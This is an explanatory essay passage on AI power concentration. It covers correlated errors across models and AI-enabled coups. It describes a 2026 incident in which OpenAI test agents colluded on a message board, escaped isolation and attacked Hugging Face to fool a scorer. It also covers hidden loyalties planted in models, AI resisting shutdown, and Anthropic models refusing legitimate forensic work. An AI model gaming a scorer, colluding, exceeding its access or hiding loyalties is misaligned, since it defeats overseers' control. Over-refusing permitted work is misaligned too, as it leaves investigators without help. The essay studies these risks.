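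Two of the paper's authors at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, write in a note about it that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other kinds of research, and growth became infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that the feedback in the model outweighs diminishing returns.

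Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will keep AI progress closer to linear than explosive. As a laboratory puts more AI agents and computing power into a problem, more of their work becomes repetitive or wasted. The index is consistent with this view so far, but its data cover a period in which people still did much of the research.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as mathematics and making code run faster, but remain mediocre at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term. A company with such AI could have an enormous lead on research benchmarks but a much smaller one in running an economy or winning a war. The same researchers still warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could lead to large differences in real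 power.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country that led in AI could come to dominate by growing faster than the others, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

At present a rich country and a poor one that both grow at 3% a year stay in the same proportion for ever. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought models this with the equation

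Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. Under this equation an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two isolated economies, one twice the size of the other. When the larger has grown fivefold, the smaller has grown by only two-thirds, and the ratio between them has gone from 2 to 6. When the larger has grown fiftyfold, the smaller has not quite doubled, and the ratio is about 51.

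Countries are not isolated, however. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. The argument therefore works only for a country with more than half of the world's output.

Forethought thinks the United States could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output, and if the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose eightfold, its share would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

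No country can make everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that if a trade war cut everyone's output to a third, a country that started with more than half would still have more than half. It adds that the country could withdraw from trade gradually and, if its economy was doubling every year, would soon make up the loss. The first reply works only if the trade war hurts both sides about equally, which is a strong assumption when one side has lost its supply of chipmaking machines.

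The winning group also has a trust problem. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might refuse to join the 51. But a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

All this requires extraordinary growth. Forethought says output would have to double every couple of years, growing about 40% a year, and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. RAND, a research organisation, simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 and estimated that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be a remarkable boom, but not enough for one country to outgrow the rest of the world.

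Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after others copied its technology. It is much less clear whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take more than 60% of the resources in space, especially if other countries saw what it was doing.

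The task is harder for a company. Even a company with a monopoly on the best AI would need machines and factories, and the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Forethought imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before rivals catch up. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months and would overtake everyone else. At Forethought's estimate of about one doubling a year after AGI, the same growth would take almost nine years. Forethought calls the scenario plausible but unlikely, though a later note on the page says a software explosion beforehand would make sufficiently fast doubling more plausible.

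### What could slow a runaway leader

Forethought considers copying by rivals the most serious obstacle to one actor pulling far ahead, and it has been the most effective one in the past. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly because they could adopt technology that others had already invented. When OpenAI announced o1, it included a graph showing how performance improved with more computing at the time of use, and the announcement made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. Rivals can also buy access to an AI and train another one on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart, though stealing an AI's weights would be faster still.

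A leader could try to stop its technology from spreading by selling nothing, but that would be expensive. For example, American AI could design better robots, but many of the factories that might build them are in Germany. American companies would compete to sell their AI's help to the factory owners, and the robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a US-led bloc extending today's export controls on AI chips, though a small group that had seized the state could also impose it.

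Companies have the same incentive to sell. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that laboratories badly want customers to adopt their systems throughout the economy, and that using AI internally does not remove bottlenecks. A company would need a lot of money, or very patient investors, to keep its best product secret for long. But it could sell an older model in the meantime, so commercial pressure limits secrecy without ruling it out.

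A limited supply of chips also slows the leader down, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. More chips need more data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But scarcity can also help a leader that gets the chips first. Forethought suggests that a company with a temporary lead could attract most of the investment, buy the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and leave its rivals unable to catch up.

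A government would have strong reasons to step in before a company became that powerful, since industrial strength on this scale could easily become military strength. The company would lobby, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the state too dependent on its services to risk disrupting them. This last tactic could work if Cotra is right about how much police forces and armies will rely on AI. If the government did take over the company, it would gain the company's lead, and only other countries would be left to resist it.

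## Why could one alignment error be worse when there is only one leading system?

If one project gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, nobody can yet rule out that its AI will turn out to be misaligned. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) writes that developers don't know how to guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that even slight misalignment could give it unintended goals such as gaining power or preserving itself. An AI with the goal of preserving itself would resist any attempt to switch it off.

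If other AI systems were about as strong, they might notice the error, contain the damage, or at least outlast it and help people recover. Set out in steps, the single-point-of-failure argument is:

1. Any project's AI might be misaligned, and the project's own tests might miss it.
2. A misaligned AI that is far stronger than everything else could defeat any attempt to correct it.
3. Independent systems of similar strength could notice the error, contain it or outlast it.
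4. In a unipolar outcome there are no such systems, so the same error is more likely to end in catastrophe.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, but the fourth is also questionable, because a single project could build several AI systems and have them monitor one another. This would probably catch some faults, but it would be a weaker check than outside monitoring. The same people would train the monitoring systems in much the same way, and whoever ran the project could switch them off.

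### The arithmetic of several projects

Let n be the number of projects and p the chance that any one of them produces a misaligned AI. If the projects fail independently of one another, the chance that they all fail is

pⁿ

and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows the real value of p, so 10% is used here only as an illustration. At that value, a single project fails 10% of the time. With three projects, all three fail 0.1% of the time, at least two fail 2.8% of the time, and at least one fails 27.1% of the time.

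Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of building a bad system, so that the risk of disaster with one project is 10%. If one sound system can contain two bad ones, having three projects cuts that risk to 0.1%. If it takes two sound systems to contain a bad one, the risk falls to 2.8%. But if one bad system is enough for a disaster, the risk rises to about 27%.

Which of these applies depends on what the misaligned system does. An AI that tried to take over the world's armies would have to beat the other AIs defending them. But an AI could release an engineered disease without beating any other AI, and two well-behaved AIs would then help only if they could find a treatment in time.

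The projects may also fail for the same reason. Suppose they all use a training method with a hidden flaw that has a 5% chance of misaligning every AI at once, and that this 5% is part of each project's 10% chance of failure. All three then fail about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding more projects barely helps, because the flaw would affect those too.

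| Outcome | One project | Three independent projects | Three projects with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is misaligned | 10% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| At least two are misaligned | – | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All are misaligned | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The shared flaw improves the result in the top row because when failures happen together, there are more cases in which nothing fails. Someone who thinks one bad AI would be fatal should therefore want projects to be as alike as possible, while someone counting on containment should want them to be different.

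Several projects can be safer than one even if containment is imperfect. Suppose that whenever at least one of the three systems is sound, the sound ones have a fixed chance of preventing a disaster. Three independent projects are then safer than one if that chance is above about 63%. With the shared flaw, the threshold rises only to about 65%, but there is much less to gain from passing it, because even perfect containment would leave a 5% risk. All these figures assume that p stays at 10% however many projects there are, and competition might well raise it.

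### Could the sound systems contain a bad one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from a more pessimistic assumption in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of how likely a single superintelligence is to shape the future. They imagine that only 10% of AGIs, which they define as strategic and power-seeking, are aligned. If a single AGI dominated, there would be a 10% chance that it was aligned. They think humanity would have better odds with a large population of superintelligences, about 10% of which would advocate for it. A critical mass of aligned systems might be enough to protect people. Even if there were too few for that, people might have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

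On their assumption, three independent projects would have a 27.1% chance of producing at least one aligned AI. In the earlier example, 27.1% was the chance of at least one bad system among mostly good ones. Here most of the systems would probably be bad, so having one good system helps only if it can protect people from the rest.

That seems difficult when misaligned systems outnumber aligned ones nine to one. The aligned systems would need the others to be divided, but misaligned systems with quite different goals might still collude, for example by agreeing to share the world's resources instead of fighting over them. The comparison with small states is not entirely reassuring either, since large states have sometimes partitioned a small one.

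Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry more about the opposite case, in which the AIs fight one another indefinitely and humanity becomes a "civilian casualty". They prefer a multipolar outcome only tentatively, and concede that a one-time gamble on a single AGI could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough.

They also ask whether a world with several AGIs would stay that way. In their model, the first AGI wants to disable every potential rival as soon as it can. It succeeds if

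attack time < lag time + defence time

The lag is how far the second AGI trails the first, and the other two quantities are how long it takes to prepare an attack and a defence. Suppose the second AGI is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare its defence. It is ready 18 days after the first AGI arrives, so if the attack takes 30 days to prepare, both survive. But if the second AGI is 60 days behind and the attack takes six days, the first wins before the second exists. The time an AGI takes to develop does not affect the comparison, provided it is the same for both.

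Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacking will be quicker than defending, and that the lag will be longer than the time needed to attack. Their evidence comes mostly from cybersecurity, where an attacker who spends a little may need to find only one hole that the defender has missed. If both sides spend heavily, the defender may find nearly all the holes, and the advantage may shift to the defender.

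If Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right, a multipolar world of AGIs could be short-lived. The leading companies are now a few months apart, which would be a very long lag if an attack took days. Three such companies might then offer no more protection than one, because an AGI can't contain a misaligned one unless it is ready in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would help by shortening the lag. However, their model assumes that the first AGI knows it is first and wants to attack at once, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

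### Do different companies' systems make the same mistakes?

Independent checks are also less useful if every system has the same blind spots. Researchers can't measure this for superintelligent systems because none exist, but they can check whether today's language models get the same questions wrong.

Different language models share errors to a large extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. As expected, models from the same company had more errors in common. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

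Later work on newer models points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

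n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4 uncorrelated judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure does not predict how often a majority of the judges will be right.

In the earlier example of three projects with a shared flaw, the correlation between any two projects' failures is 0.47. The example is not extreme if misalignment is about as correlated as these judges' errors, but that assumption is very uncertain.

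Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all models fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted. Chen attributes the excess to common causes that affect all the models, which pairwise correlations cannot capture. The result rests on only those 17 problems, though, and a faulty answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

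Even when one system is right, people may not be able to tell which. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

The evidence on whether leading systems make independent errors is mixed, and results vary so much by task that no single number can represent their independence. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of between 0.38 and 0.65 for five models on 500 calculation problems, and treats the failures as only partly shared. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.90 across a group of models, but 0.12 between Claude and Google's Gemini.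 Those two also performed best, which doesn't fit the idea that better models always become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 for the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A mistake about Colombian law is also very different from a hidden goal, since two AIs could fail the same exam questions and have different goals, or do equally well and share a dangerous one. These studies are more relevant to whether one company's AI would notice a fault in another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI inspecting a rival's work could miss a serious fault for the same reason.

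The best second opinion may therefore come from a different system, even a weaker one. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from about 1.9 to 3.8. This somewhat helps the case for a single project, which could keep older, independently built systems to inspect its leading one. But a weak system that detects a fault in a much stronger one can't correct it unless someone with the power to intervene heeds the warning.

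### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security holes in software. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. Some agents found that they could leave messages for others in a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. They also gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

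OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Nothing suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Still, this was a real alignment failure at a leading developer while many other AI companies were operating, so it is a small test of whether independent systems help.

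They clearly helped to detect the attack. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring and made it public on 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI did not receive the alert that started its investigation until 19 July, and connected the agents to the attack a day later. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

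Having AI from several suppliers also helped. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, ran it on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. If OpenAI's models had been the only capable ones, Hugging Face would have had to rely on them to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models.

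The outside researchers were in roughly that position. They had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of it lying to them, but they could not rule that out and were not confident they would have noticed.

The evidence on containment is weaker. Hugging Face closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But by the morning of 12 July the attack was already losing momentum, because many of the agents' runs had ended and because it had produced little that would help them fool the scorer. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July. They stopped when OpenAI began to shut down the test runs, which nobody outside the company could have done. An AI would be much harder to contain if its developer had lost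 control of it or did not want to stop it, and the incident is little evidence of how well other developers' systems would cope with that.

The attack does, however, strengthen the worry about collusion. The agents had separate tasks and no instructions to work together, yet over 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside what they were supposed to do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so two different models cooperated.

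A thousand agents from one developer may behave more like one system than a thousand independent ones, and they should be counted that way in estimates of the risk. This weakens the idea that a single project could make itself safe by having its AI systems watch one another.

The incident also suggests another way for failures to spread. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the causes. In one case an agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Persuasion of this kind could spread a bad goal to systems with no flaw in common, as long as they could exchange messages. Whether it would work across companies is unknown, because all the agents involved came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might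 explain part of the behaviour, and another company's agents might have responded differently.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI paid neither METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, nor Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt is chief scientist. But OpenAI chose the period and could remove confidential information from the published account. The researchers spent six days at its offices and could not question the research model behind most of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should also trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI had a reason to let outsiders in because it had competitors, customers and regulators to reassure. A company with no rivals and no government able to restrain it would have less reason to do so.

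### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio proposed in 2023 to build independent checks rather than wait for competition to supply them. A group of democracies would fund a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, each working on AI that could defend people against a rogue AI. The laboratories would share their advances with one another but keep them secret from everyone else, so that neither criminals nor a rogue AI could study the defences. If one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, it would face several good AIs that were at least as capable. The same balance would protect the group if a member country stopped being a democracy.

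For this to work, no laboratory can be far ahead of the others. Bengio therefore wants them to be non-profits, because a company would be tempted to keep an important discovery to itself. He also wants their rules to forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the network and set safety standards, but each laboratory would stay independent of governments and of any single controlling authority, which would itself be a single point of failure.

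The proposal deals with several of the weaknesses in the third premise by keeping the lag between projects short and giving the laboratories an explicit duty to contain one another's mistakes. But the laboratories would also have to keep up with commercial developers, since a rogue AI might come from outside the network and be stronger than anything inside it. Governments would have to provide a great deal of money and computing power for this without asking for military or economic advantages in return.

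Sharing keeps the laboratories equally capable, but it could also give them all the same flaw. If one developed a better training method that subtly misaligned its AI, the others would probably adopt it within months, and common safety standards could leave them all with the same blind spots. Governments might also agree on mistaken values for every laboratory, which better engineering would not correct. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue different approaches, which would reduce the danger. They might also share what makes their systems more capable while each kept its own way of aligning them, but it isn't clear that the two can be separated, since the same training often shapes both what an AI can do and what it tries to do.

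## How could control of AI free a ruler from needing other people?

A single AI project would be unsafe even if its systems were perfectly aligned and did exactly what their controller wanted. The controller could give them work that rulers have always needed other people to do, and those people would lose their chance to refuse. The result might be an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The seizure might also happen slowly, without anyone obviously breaking the law.

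### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs people to collect taxes, run the power stations and arrest the opposition. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, sets out a theory of this dependence called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. The coalition may be close to half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers, officials and party bosses in a dictatorship.

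Rulers hold their coalition together by rewarding it, and the best kind of reward depends on how many people they have to satisfy. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on 1,000 supporters can give each $1 million. If the ruler needs 10 million supporters, the same money comes to $100 each, and roads, courts and schools that everyone can use will probably win more support. According to the theory, this is why democratic leaders usually treat their people better, even if they are no kinder than dictators.

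Supporters also have more reason to stay loyal when the coalition is a small share of the selectorate. Suppose a dictator's 1,000 supporters come from a selectorate of a million people, any of whom could support a rival instead. A supporter who helps a rival take power has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a place in the new coalition, so staying loyal is safer. If the coalition were half the selectorate, the chance would be 1 in 2, and changing sides would be much less risky.

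Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that most of the statistical support for the theory disappeared once they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests that they thought upheld it. The worry about AI depends only on the more modest claim that rulers have to satisfy the people who could bring them down.

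A failed coup in Germany shows how many kinds of people a ruler can need. In March 1920 the government tried to disband a right-wing naval brigade. About 5,000 of its men marched into Berlin, and most of the army's commanders refused to fire on them. The government fled, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, declared himself chancellor. His soldiers obeyed him, but few others did. A general strike shut down Berlin's trams, gas and electricity, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank would not give him money. Kapp gave up after four days.

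Refusal often fails to prevent coups. More than 200 succeeded around the world between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. But mature democracies rarely experience even an attempt, because most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so an officer considering a coup has good reason to doubt that anyone will follow.

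### What changes when AI does the work

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people, particularly once it could also operate robots that replaced soldiers and manual workers.

By their estimate, an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-equivalent system by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes that AI will by then need no more computation than a human brain does for the same work. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. Robots need much more technical progress before they can match people at every physical job, so AI could automate offices long before armies.

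In selectorate theory's terms, AI would shrink the winning coalition. If it took over the work of 990 of the dictator's 1,000 supporters, the dictator could pay the other ten as before and keep $990 million. Those ten would also have more reason to obey, because a rival with the same AI would need only ten people from the pool of a million, which would cut each supporter's chance of a place in the rival's coalition to 1 in 100,000.

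This calculation treats supporters as interchangeable, but the last ten might not be. The people who could retrain the AI or switch it off would have enormous leverage over the ruler, but only until AI could do their jobs too.

Taxpayers could lose influence in a similar way. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable than those that depend on their citizens' taxes, and Forethought expects that revenue from AI projects could have the same effect. Rulers who could fund the state by taxing a few data centres would have less financial reason to care whether most people prospered. Oil revenue doesn't always undermine accountability, since Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still had jobs and could strike, whereas 80,000 Hours warns that AI could displace human workers and leave the vast majority of people with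 much less economic and political power.

If AI systems had been running the ministries and power stations and had obeyed Kapp, they could have kept Berlin going through the strike. But they could also have sided with the elected government and refused his orders, as the strikers did. Forethought's report is mostly about how such systems could end up obeying one person.

### AI that answers to one leader

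Leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could train AI to obey one person unconditionally. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default. Many people would want government and military AI to follow the law, and the designers would face a lot of scrutiny. But leaders have ordinary reasons to prefer obedient AI, even if they don't plan to seize power.

Forethought gives three invented examples:

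- A company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity.
- An army facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first.
- A popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it.

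Each person in these examples gets an AI workforce that would help with a coup, even if that person isn't planning one, and a later leader could inherit the workforce.

It is also hard to say what the AI should do instead. Presidents and generals have real authority, and an army that ignored them would be dangerous in a different way. Laws, orders and moral rules can conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim that the law supports them, and an AI might not know enough to judge between them.

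A single project makes this kind of loyalty easier to obtain. If several companies supply the government, a president who wants more obedient AI has to persuade or coerce each of them. Forethought points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. If a state project had no competitors, there would be no outside supplier to insist on terms, and engineers who resigned in protest would have no rival laboratory to join.

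Having several suppliers could backfire, though, if the government bought only from the most compliant one. Forethought therefore recommends that militaries use AI from several independent projects to develop their systems, and that no individual be able to command enough of those systems to stage a coup.

### AI with a hidden loyalty

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Cotra, for example, worries that police and military AI might be loyal to a company's chief executive. Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this, though government officials, senior employees and foreign powers might also try.

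Researchers have already trained models that hide their true goals until they have a chance to act on them. Forethought acknowledges that these deceptions are basic and easy to discover, and that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty today would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. It expects the task to become easier once AI develops AI, because few human colleagues might be left to notice. An AI that was already loyal to the chief executive could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, so that later models would already have it when the government and the army began using them.

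Methods for detecting hidden loyalties in AI might improve as fast as methods for creating them. Forethought leaves this possibility open and says that hidden loyalties need not be harder to find than to create. But inspectors would need access to the leading project's systems and their training data, and AI good enough to examine those systems.

If there were only one leading project, it would probably become the main supplier of AI for designing military systems, and others might lack the expertise to check its work. The state would then have to trust the project's assurances. If several projects were about equally capable, each could examine the others' models, and a conspirator would have to corrupt more than one project to control most of the army. Different companies' models already share some errors, which suggests that these inspections would miss some problems, but they would still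 be much better than having a single project inspect itself.

### Capabilities that nobody else has

Exclusive access to powerful AI could help someone take power even if the government and army used very little AI. A person with sole use of millions of superhuman strategists, lawyers and engineers could plan better than any opponent. Forethought also worries that such a person could secretly build up a military force, because the work would not require a large human workforce that could raise the alarm. It accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, groups could keep one another in check, and a small group would still struggle to take over a country.

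Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects could fall as costs rise, as automated research puts one developer ahead, or as a government merges the others for security. Within each project, fewer people might have access to the best models. Many employees can now use versions with few safety restrictions, but a project with very dangerous systems would have good reasons to limit that access. A chief executive might get an exemption by saying that monitoring slowed the company's work, and a head of state could cite national security.

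Safety measures that restrict who can use a model can increase the danger of a coup. Anthropic let partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview early. If a future project instead gave only five officials access to a more powerful model, criminals would have more trouble getting hold of it, but those five could abuse it more easily.

If a single project leads AI development, only its insiders have access to the most advanced AI. Outsiders have no comparable AI to help them notice or resist what the insiders are doing, and may not even know how far ahead the insiders are. Competition between projects would not fully solve this, because a few people inside each company might still have AI far better than anything available to the public or the legislature. Forethought considers the risk "significantly higher" with one project but still serious with several.

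Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus combines all these dangers. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one authority, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, he has his AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. The army tests the systems but doesn't detect this loyalty, because no other project is advanced enough to help with the tests. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves uses the army's robots to take over.

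Reeves starts out wanting to prevent a disaster. Good intentions may or may not make someone in his position safe, but nobody else in the story can judge his intentions and stop him.

### Losing a democracy slowly

Many elected leaders have gained excessive power without a coup, by weakening the courts, the press and the electoral authorities one at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites figures from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, showing that the average person had only as much democracy in 2024 as in 1985. Almost 40% of the world's people live in countries becoming more autocratic, and about 5% in countries becoming more democratic. Advanced AI did not cause this decline, which began in 2009 or earlier according to these figures.

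AI could make the same process easier. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a government could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages, and prosecute any offence it found while ignoring offences by its friends. Each case might be legal. Under an honest government, the same AI could make tax collection fairer and public services better, so voters might welcome it.

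Civil servants often slow such campaigns down by interpreting orders narrowly, leaking them or refusing to carry them out. AI replacements might do none of these things. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. An election commissioner who resigns in protest at least warns the public that something is wrong.

A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to find legal loopholes, win elections by large margins and discredit opponents. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps its best systems for himself. His party wins landslides with finely tuned propaganda, and he uses a staged emergency to claim extra powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people are able or willing to object.

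People might also stop objecting because they rely on AI to understand what is happening. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a few people could come to shape other people's information and ideological commitments, until "really just a handful" controlled the political decisions that mattered. If one project supplied nearly everyone's AI adviser, a slight bias in its answers could affect voters, journalists and judges at once. With several advisers, people could at least compare answers.

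Gradual change gives opponents more time than a coup does, and they would have some useful tools. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who conducted the interview, reports that Hadshar favours AI tools that help people make sense of the world, and wants several branches of government to have access to the best systems. With that access, a parliament could use AI to read a 2,000-page emergency bill the same night the president's AI wrote it. But if the parliament's AI came from the president's own project, the parliament would first have to make sure it wasn't designed to favour the president.

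### How likely are the different routes?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned with the people who control it. If there were a 50% chance that both assumptions are true, the risk from the paths in the post would be about 12%, plus any risk that remains if either assumption is false.

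Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates them lower mainly because a company's own government could stop it, as Forethought also argued.

These figures are mostly judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. Breaking a forecast into smaller questions can expose inconsistencies, but it can't supply missing evidence, and small errors can compound. For example, if a route needs four things to happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, its overall chance is 24%. At 60% each it is 13%, and at 80% it is 41%. Few people could say with confidence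 whether an unprecedented political event was 60% or 80% likely.

The report on coups, Hadshar's profile and these estimates all come from people writing for or working at Forethought, so the post doesn't independently confirm Forethought's earlier work. The LessWrong post *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* lists only three groups, including Forethought, as doing most of the research in this area, and its author belongs to one of them. The 23% is best read as the view of one person who has thought carefully about the subject, and another careful person could reasonably say 5% or 40%.

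The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total, because anyone can check that governments have armies and companies do not. The ranking suggests that putting a single project under government control would guard against the smaller danger but increase the larger one. A national project would bring a head of government and the leading developers together from the start. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do it to reduce other risks.

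Amodei has raised a similar concern. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some form of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. He has an interest in saying this because a government might want to take over the company he heads, but the estimates suggest that, if anything, he understates the danger from governments.

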